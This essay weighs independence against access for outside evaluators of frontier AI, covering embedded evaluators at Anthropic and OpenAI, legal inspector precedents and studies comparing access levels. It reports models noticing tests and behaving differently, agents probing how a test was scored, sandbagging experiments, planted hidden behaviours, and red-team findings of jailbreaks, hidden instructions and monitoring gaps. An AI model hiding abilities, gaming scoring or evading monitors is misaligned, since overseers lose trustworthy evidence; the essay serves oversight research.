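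The draft federal bill that would shield evaluators from lawsuits would also make CAISI the main licensing body for private verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues think that an organisation that licenses evaluators should not conduct evaluations itself, because that would create a conflict of interest. If Congress followed both ideas, CAISI's staff would have to stop testing models and supervise other people's tests instead.

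### Can a distant evaluator see enough?

Independence is of little use to evaluators who can't see the evidence they need. Apollo Research (2026) gives the example that some models recognise when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere. One of the main ways to detect this recognition is to read the model's written reasoning, but under voluntary arrangements evaluators can do so only if the developer lets them. An evaluator who sees only the final answers might pass a model that behaved well because it had noticed the test.

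Supporters of distance reply that they want evaluators who are independent of the developer but still understand its system. When NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, collected comments on AI accountability, the software organisation Mozilla told it that reliable audits require good incentives, independence and sufficient access. Kalkar and colleagues describe how evaluators might get that access without relying on the developer's goodwill. Before testing begins, the evaluators would write down the question, the version of the system and the information they need. The oversight body would check that the request is proportionate. If the developer objected, it could suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. EU law already has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from large online platforms.

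If the developer still withholds something, the evaluators report what passed, what failed and what they could not assess. Kalkar and colleagues would make "insufficient evidence" a valid result, so that a developer could no longer get a clean report by hiding information.

Kalkar and colleagues criticise the growing interest in evaluators who work inside developers on the developers' terms, an arrangement they think invites capture. They also want evaluators to provide evidence that their methods suit the question they are asked. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make results useful now that major companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. Access alone doesn't guarantee useful results, because an evaluator may see everything and still run a bad test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing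 control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test.

Distance can improve some tests. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models in a sealed-off environment on data their developers have not seen (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026). Developers can't train a model on questions they don't have, so a good score is better evidence of what the model can do. The first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. These are much easier to isolate than a test attack on a company's safeguards, where inside knowledge helps.

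The reply is therefore a good plan for a law but less helpful to government evaluators who don't have one. UK AISI and CAISI could start publishing findings of "insufficient evidence" now if their agreements and ministers allowed it. But a developer that disliked such a finding could still withhold its next model from them until release, and no arbitrator could overrule that decision.

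## The case for evaluators who work inside the company under protective rules

Some researchers think evaluators could see as much as a senior employee sees and still report freely, as long as both sides settle the terms before the work begins. Supporters of partnership and supporters of distance mostly accept that evaluators have to give up some independence to get access, but these researchers disagree.

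If evaluators have to ask separately for each model, document or interview, the developer has many chances to refuse, including just after they have found something embarrassing. If one agreement settles what they can access and publish at the start, the developer has to decide before anyone knows what they will find. It could still shut them out later, but only by breaking the agreement.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) set out this position in detail in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Several of them work at GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI. They propose "embedded assessments", in which evaluators would have access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They want developers to start hosting these assessments now.

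### What evaluators could examine from inside

Outside evaluators mostly test models that are nearly ready for release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that this is too late for some of the most serious risks. Developers use their newest models internally, often long before release, so a model could do damage before any outsider has tested it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal testing, and Apollo says a test of the final version could not have caught it.

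Charnock and colleagues therefore concentrate on how developers use AI internally. At a minimum, they want evaluators to examine monitoring, security controls and alignment.

Developers monitor their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters and recognise harmful behaviour, and whether somebody reviews the alarms in time to prevent harm. A developer's own figures can be misleading. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of agent traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

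Security controls are supposed to hold when monitoring fails. To test them, evaluators might instruct a capable model to try to escape the closed environment it runs in, or check whether agents have passwords and permissions their tasks don't require. These tests would expose some of the developer's most sensitive systems, and Charnock and colleagues did not know of anyone who had tried them.

To check a model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend, evaluators would test versions saved at different points in training, because a bad tendency can appear halfway through and later stop showing. For example, the possibility of being in a test came up in the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model about 2% of the time early in one phase of training and more than 20% of the time later. Someone who saw only the finished model could not tell when that change happened or what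 caused it.

Evaluators who work inside the company can also check one kind of evidence against another. If a document gives a success rate for a monitor, they can attack the monitor themselves and then ask the engineers who built it where they think it is weakest.

Evaluators inside the company would also be less constrained by launch dates. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. A permanent team would already know the company's systems and would probably have tested earlier versions of the model.

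Developers have their own security reasons to prefer that evaluators work on site. A remote evaluator needs login details that attackers could steal, and may have weaker security than the developer. In its own offices, the developer can supply the laptops, log what evaluators do on them and stop files from leaving. It may therefore let evaluators see material on site that it would not send them.

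### Terms to fix in advance

"Employee-like access" is vague, since a junior employee may not see much. Charnock and colleagues define it as the access given to the developer's own staff who assess similar risks, or to its senior alignment researchers. The developer would grant requests for more information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell the evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present inside the company continuously, mainly because internal systems change so fast that findings soon go out of date. Continuous presence also stops a developer from inviting evaluators only when it expects a good result. Where there are too few evaluators for this, Charnock and colleagues would accept repeated visits as a stopgap, with extra visits after serious incidents.

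Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet acted on. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just for being unflattering. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

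Under the agreement, evaluators would report serious problems to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body if the response was inadequate. Charnock and colleagues want the worst cases to go on to a government body, but they expect this to be difficult to establish while assessments are voluntary. The company would also promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and evaluators would keep their rights as whistleblowers.

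Charnock and colleagues also discuss, but don't recommend, an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would bring back the problem the agreement was meant to solve, because the developer would again decide whether the findings are published after learning what they are.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a shorter list of demands, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

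- Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern their organisations, have no other significant business with them and pay nothing that depends on the findings.
- Each developer hosts several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements, both with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board directly. Redaction is time-limited and covers only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
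- Developers can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. This requires protection from lawsuits and funding that would continue after a harsh report.
- Access matches that of highly privileged employees and includes candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Secure funding is probably the hardest of these to get from a contract. A contract can stop a developer from suing its evaluators or cutting off their pay halfway through a job, but once it expires, the developer can choose someone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

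### Early trials at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Some agent activity went unmonitored, and the monitors could miss harmful behaviour in the activity they covered. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps in less than a day.

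METR said one of the flaws would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for evaluators working inside the company. But the trial was a one-off that covered only some of the monitoring, and plans for a follow-up were tentative. METR's public report also doesn't describe any agreed procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix something.

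METR's second assessment, with Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to more visits when they had further questions. They concluded that the agents had largely been trying to learn how the test was scored.

A few evaluators had to examine a large body of evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on a message board that the agents had used. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, and they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description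 of the investigation's scope and terms.

The same two organisations also tested OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, in what seems to have been a separate exercise. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

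OpenAI received a 61-page report from this exercise, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact the summary and that they would not disclose the redactions. So the evaluators who got access to OpenAI's code also accepted unusually weak rules on publication. One case can't show that developers generally demand less openness in return for more access, and METR and Redwood expect to be able to say more in future. But this case doesn't yet support the claim that evaluators can have both access and openness.

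### What became of the promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's internal risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic said many details were still undecided, including what the evaluators should be able to see and how they should report.

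The choice of Accenture was awkward because the Forum published its letter on the same day, and Accenture seems to fail the letter's first condition because it has other significant business with Anthropic. The two companies had already formed a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large firms, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). An evaluation that damaged Claude's reputation could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this.

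Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluations. It says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was talking to METR about taking part using METR's own funding. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

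The Accenture deal isn't exclusive, and Anthropic said it would announce other evaluators "in the coming weeks", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This could partly meet the Forum's second condition.

In November METR published a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR interview researchers and see sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR discloses at the top of the report that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

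Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised.

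METR's right to describe the redactions helped here by letting readers know how much of the case they can't see. But the example also reveals a weakness in the plan for limited redaction. The evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving may also be what its rivals most want, so most of a report could be redacted even under a rule that allows only genuine secrets to be removed.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with four organisations. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will study alignment in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI also expects METR to test the monitoring again. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help find and correct problems during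 training. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its work is closer to technical help than to an outside check.

The terms of Apollo's pilot are the best known. They come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The table compares these terms with what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

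| Term | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Continuous | Six people for four months |
| Systems and records | The same as comparable senior staff | What OpenAI agrees to show for particular claims, models and periods |
| Employees | Interviews, meetings and internal messages | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Reports | Detailed, at least quarterly | Two, with methods, conclusions and limitations |
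| Redaction | Sensitive information only | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Saying what is missing | Evaluators say whether redactions affect the conclusions | Apollo can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

The last two rows are close to the recommendations, but the rows on access are much further from them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said the company was quietly walking back Altman's promise. Both criticisms appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered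 that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it is most restrictive when an employee knows about a problem that nobody has written down. Finding such problems is one of the main reasons to work inside a company.

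Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the four organisations are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's promise. His assessment seems right. The comparison also shows that a promise of access means little until someone defines it, since Altman's phrase could describe a team with free access to the whole company or six visitors with a list of approved contacts.

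### Inspectors whom the law places inside firms

Several American industries have had government inspectors on their premises for decades. These inspectors are the best precedent for combining deep access with independence, and the law gives them much of what AI evaluators are trying to negotiate for.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Its authority comes from section 50.70 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, which requires the plant to give them access equivalent to that of regular employees. "Employee-like access" is therefore a fairly old idea, and nuclear plant operators don't decide what it means.

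Section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code gives national bank examiners their powers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises these banks, keeps examiners permanently on site only at those with more than $500 billion in assets. A similar threshold for AI would probably cover only a few developers, making staffing more manageable.

Slaughterhouses have the strictest arrangement. Under section 603 of Title 21 and the rules of the Agriculture Department's inspection service, nobody may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so production stops if the inspector leaves. An AI developer that loses its embedded evaluators gets some bad publicity but keeps working.

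Different people can hold a permanent post in turn. Charnock and colleagues name nuclear power, banking and auditing as fields where staff must rotate or observe a cooling-off period. Under the clearest of these rules, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work, including consulting, from an institution they supervised. Senior members of an audit team face a similar one-year bar on taking top financial jobs at a client.

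Rotation is harder to copy in AI because each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, and few people have the skills. Charnock and colleagues don't propose a limit on how many years an evaluator can stay. As a substitute for rotation, they suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review their findings regularly. How much a long posting softens an inspector's judgement is an empirical question.

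A cooling-off period in AI could stop evaluators from trying to please a future employer, but it would have to cover the developer they assessed. It would have to cover that developer's competitors as well to stop secrets from reaching a rival. Such a rule would shut departing evaluators out of most of the leading AI companies for a year, so they might need to be paid for that year too. A developer's own engineers can often move straight to a rival, which is why Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators under strong restrictions could be the smaller risk.

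Inspected parties keep some control even when the inspection has a legal basis. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a government's approval for each inspector it sends to check that country's civilian nuclear material, partly to protect industrial secrets. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, its team works in a lockable office and can read the relevant systems but not change them. AI developers could reasonably ask for similar measures. Such controls matter less when the inspected party can't cancel the inspection.

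### Should government staff fill the posts?

The evaluators in these trials and programmes all come from private bodies. Anka Reuel of Stanford University, one of Charnock's co-authors, told NPR that government agencies could be evaluators too. Moving some UK AISI or CAISI staff into AI companies would be a natural next step.

Legal authority is the main argument for using officials, but they would have it only if Parliament or Congress created a right of entry like the one at nuclear plants. A UK AISI employee who moved into OpenAI's offices today would be a guest, just as METR's researchers are. A legislature could also give the right of entry to licensed private evaluators, though people would probably accept compulsory entry more readily from a public body.

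Officials already have the advantage of security clearances, as the NNSA's part in the nuclear classifier showed. A cleared official inside a developer could compare logs of suspicious conversations with intelligence about real weapons programmes or hacking groups, which few people at METR or Accenture could do.

Staffing and funding are serious obstacles. Placing a team the size of Apollo's at each of five developers would take 30 people at a time, almost a third of UK AISI's technical staff, away from other work. CAISI is worse placed. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year, or at least twenty times CAISI's annual budget. The AI analysis for the six-day investigation at OpenAI would have cost 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

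Pay adds to the difficulty, because developers compete for the same people and can offer far more than a ministry. A cooling-off period would make a government post even less attractive. The United States does staff nuclear plants and the largest banks this way, so a government willing to spend the money can solve the problem, but training enough people would take years.

Developers may fear government officials more than private evaluators such as METR. Charnock and colleagues expect that companies would be less willing to volunteer if evaluators could report directly to the government. Courts can also order the disclosure of private evaluators' records, as when a federal judge made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. But the government already has any notes its own officials take. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face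 break-in and dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably hesitate to let any government employee read its internal messages.

Employees who would tell a METR researcher about a safety problem over lunch may say less to a government official who could start an investigation. A law could limit how prosecutors use what embedded officials learn, but the public might then object that its own inspectors had seen an offence and could do nothing about it.

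A mixed arrangement would avoid some of these problems. Private specialists could do most of the daily testing, and a few cleared officials could have the right to read the complete reports. In the summer of 2026, those officials could have read all 61 pages on OpenAI's monitoring, and in November they could have read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Reading reports takes far fewer people than testing models, and it would let someone outside the company check whether the redactions hid only what they should. Charnock and colleagues propose something narrower, a largely unredacted report to a government body in particularly serious cases. If officials received every report, evaluators wouldn't have to decide which cases are serious enough, but developers would have to trust the government with many more of their secrets.

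## Does closer access find more problems?

The arguments for partnership and for embedded evaluators both depend on the assumption that people who see more of a system find more of its flaws. Government testers have found serious flaws with help from inside a company, but nobody seems to have published a trial in which the same team attacked a commercial system with and without that help. Most of what the public knows comes from the developers, and the only direct comparisons were done on models in which researchers had planted the flaws.

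### Three joint exercises in 2025

CAISI's work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent relied least on inside access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its staff understand how the system was built, but they later red-teamed the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker, under certain conditions, take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

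At first neither flaw looked usable because of OpenAI's other protections. OpenAI attributes this view to CAISI, while CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes it to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI then combined the flaws with a known type of attack that hijacks AI agents, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. The CAISI team included experts in cybersecurity and AI agents, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for flaws.

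UK AISI had much deeper access when it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards, including account bans, and built special configurations in response to what the testers found.

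UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of its findings were universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on many forbidden requests. Others were faults in how OpenAI had configured its products, which could let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further.

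According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, the testers could still find universal attacks that got past the whole system, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker who did the same.

In the remaining exercise, both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to detect attempts to misuse its models. They tested several versions, including some on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic gave them classifier scores, design documents, and models with every level of protection from none to full, so testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

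The institutes' testers found that hidden instructions could mislead early versions of Anthropic's filters, that disguised or encoded requests could get past them, and that some universal jailbreaks worked. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after one jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically. The software had recently produced another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards when the company published its account. Anthropic did not say how many vulnerabilities the institutes found, how often the attacks worked or which institute found what.

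The companies wrote both accounts. CAISI's own notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), contains no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts. Developers have a reason to publicise flaws they have already fixed, so the accounts are good evidence that the testers found real problems but poor evidence of how many remained.

### What the inside access added

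Neither company sorted the findings by the access that produced them, but the accounts give some clues.

A skilled outsider could probably have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, since CAISI's final attack worked on a product OpenAI had already released. Early access to the system may have saved CAISI a lot of time, but OpenAI doesn't say how much.

The failures in OpenAI's monitoring are better evidence for the value of deep access. OpenAI says some of them would have been much harder to find without UK AISI's expertise and access. The configuration faults probably fall somewhere in between. An outsider might have found one by chance in the finished product, but would have had difficulty telling whether anyone had noticed without seeing the moderation system.

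Outsiders could not have tested Anthropic's filters before release. Some of the weaknesses were of a familiar kind, such as letting disguised requests through, and a public bug bounty might have exposed them later. Others involved attacks tailored to Anthropic's defences, which are presumably much easier to design for someone who has read the plans. Even if access only means finding a flaw sooner, that can be very useful, because a flaw in a prototype hasn't yet harmed anyone.

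The effect of access is also hard to separate from the other unusual features of these exercises. The testers were specialists who had months to work and could talk to the engineers. METR's report that one flaw at Anthropic was far from obvious without inside knowledge has the same limitation, because no second researcher tried to find the flaw without that knowledge. Institutes and developers could resolve much of this uncertainty with little effort by recording what the testers were using when they found each flaw.

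### Levels of access and missed dangers

"Deep access" can mean many things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026), which predates the proposal for embedded assessments, defines three levels of access. Evaluators with black-box access can only put questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, and white-box access expands that to a full one.

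| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Helpful-only version, written reasoning, a switch for the filters | Fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word, the filters' responses | Full view of the model's internal activity, direct tests of the filters |
| Information | Outline of the training data, list of safeguards, basic statements about internal tests | Detailed description of how the developer tested the model | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data |
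| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1, the lowest access level, gives evaluators far more than a paying customer gets. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government testers mostly AL1 access, with parts of AL2, such as classifier scores. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, announced that November, may change this.

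Charnock and colleagues think their levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they admit the code is open to interpretation.

Supporters of deeper access argue mainly that it reduces false negatives, cases where a model has a dangerous ability and the tests miss it. Tests can miss an ability partly because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. Evaluators who collect 200 answers have about an 82% chance of never seeing it. If they can read the probabilities the model assigns to each word, they can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, but they still have to know which answer to look for.

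Fine-tuning and the developer's internal results can also reveal abilities that prompting missed, but using them takes time. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed for technical reasons. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company can therefore work closely with an institute on safeguards for months and still give it little time to test a new model.

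More access can also make evaluators less likely to overstate a model's capabilities, because it lets them repeat a test and understand its context.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors can scrutinize a model much more thoroughly if they can see its inner workings and how it was developed than if they can only query it. It also argues that readers need to know what access auditors had in order to interpret an audit, which is true whether or not deeper access finds more problems.

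The reasoning about false negatives is convincing, but Charnock and colleagues set out to classify types of access and did not run an experiment. The evidence they cite for white-box methods comes from open-source models. Evaluators who have these tools may still not use them well.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know the right answer, so they can directly compare tools for finding such flaws. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and succeeded if any of them was right.

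The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58% without looking inside the model.

White-box tools did worse than this. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. One tool, designed to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

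Closer access to a model therefore doesn't guarantee finding more problems. Some white-box tools produced useful evidence, but the investigator often neglected them, mistook noise for a signal or failed to form a guess from a clue. A team of experts might do better. The result also gives less support to shallow access than it seems to, because the best tool sent the model raw text outside the usual chat format, which commercial chatbots generally don't allow.

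*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing how one team did with different levels of access. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which would underperform on certain tests, and gave the models distracting habits that could make honest ones look suspicious. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

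The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. They were then given another 80 person-hours and allowed to train the models, and they classified two correctly.

The extra access exposed the sandbagger the investigators had missed, so it reduced false negatives. But it doesn't seem to have cleared any of the honest models, and a team that labelled all five models sandbaggers would also have scored two. The investigators had also spent longer on the problem by then, which may explain part of the improvement.

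Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct example from the relevant test, both sandbaggers performed at full strength. Evaluators who are allowed to fine-tune a model could therefore measure a hidden ability without first proving that the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be easier to correct than a model that had developed its own reasons for hiding an ability. The scores come from one team and very few models, so they can't show how often either method would work elsewhere.

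### Do tests without safeguards exaggerate the danger?

At OpenAI, UK AISI could set off alarms without losing its account and could read the monitors' reasoning as it refined an attack, advantages that no criminal would have. A critic can object that a success under these conditions exaggerates the danger, because nobody outside the company can attack the system this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this objection some support by arguing for black-box access as a minimum, partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

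OpenAI concedes the factual part of the objection. (The objection doesn't apply to CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked on the released product.) But tests with safeguards switched off show what the model could do if its defences failed, which a developer needs to know before deciding how strong those defences should be. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

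Government testers also have much less time than attackers, who can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. Inside information partly makes up for this by letting a small team find within weeks what a larger number of outsiders might find over a year. No one knows how closely this kind of testing imitates what those outsiders would do.

Account bans are less effective when attackers can easily open new accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 200 attempts to develop and each attempt has a 2% chance of triggering a ban. An attacker with only one account would have less than a 2% chance of finishing. An attacker who could open a new account after every ban, and who kept what they had learned, would expect to lose about four accounts before succeeding. A test with bans switched off is therefore misleading about the first attacker but only slightly misleading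 about the second.

Evaluators can answer most of the objection by reporting both kinds of result and how many alarms a successful attack set off. OpenAI partly does this, reporting that the late attacks triggered many alarms but giving no figures.

### When bank examiners moved away

Studies of bank supervision have much larger samples, although they test physical closeness rather than access to a system. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, does much of its daily work from more than 60 local offices. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied what happened to banks when the OCC closed the office that supervised them.

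*Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) uses old internal telephone directories to trace the offices of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) from 1984 to 2014. It compares banks whose local OCC office had closed with other banks in the same metropolitan area at the same time, so that a change in the local economy would affect both groups. The OCC usually closed a small office because a larger one nearby was losing business, rather than because the small office's own banks were in trouble.

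After a closure, the affected banks' core capital, the money that absorbs losses, fell by 3.7% as a share of assets relative to the other banks. A bank with capital worth 8% of its assets, for example, would have dropped to about 7.7%. The affected banks also increased dividends by 10% more than the comparison banks did, so losses on bad loans alone do not explain the fall. Failures rose two to three years later. The estimates in Gopalan, Kalda and Manela's 2017 slides for *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* imply an increase of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, which is small for any one bank but matters across hundreds of them.

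Several checks support the result. The OCC does not supervise state-chartered banks, and those in the same places showed no effect. When the OCC opened an office, nearby banks became more cautious by a similar amount. The effect also tended to be larger where a closure lengthened the examiners' drive, though in the 2017 slides this pattern was statistically weak for all banks combined.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2024), in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found much the same for community banks under three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. Banks that lost their local office increased lending by 6–10% and took more risk. Those that lost it before the 2008–09 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it. The average increase in risk suggests that nearby examiners had not mainly been doing the banks favours, because moving such examiners away should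 have made the banks safer.

This is evidence that distance has drawbacks. But a distant bank examiner has the same legal right to see the books as a nearby one. The nearby examiner gets a better sense of what the books leave out, such as the bank's attitude to risk and the quality of its managers. The closest equivalent in AI would be regular conversations with a developer's engineers, so the studies offer little guidance on whether evaluators need to fine-tune a model or see its internal activity.

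Bank examiners can also act on what they learn. They often require a bank to hold more capital than the legal minimum, whereas UK AISI and CAISI can't order a developer to do anything. Both studies measured how banks behaved rather than how many problems examiners found. Banks may have taken more risks because they felt less watched, or because they had lost useful advice, for which Lim and colleagues find some evidence. A voluntary evaluator could offer advice too, but would probably deter much less risk-taking.

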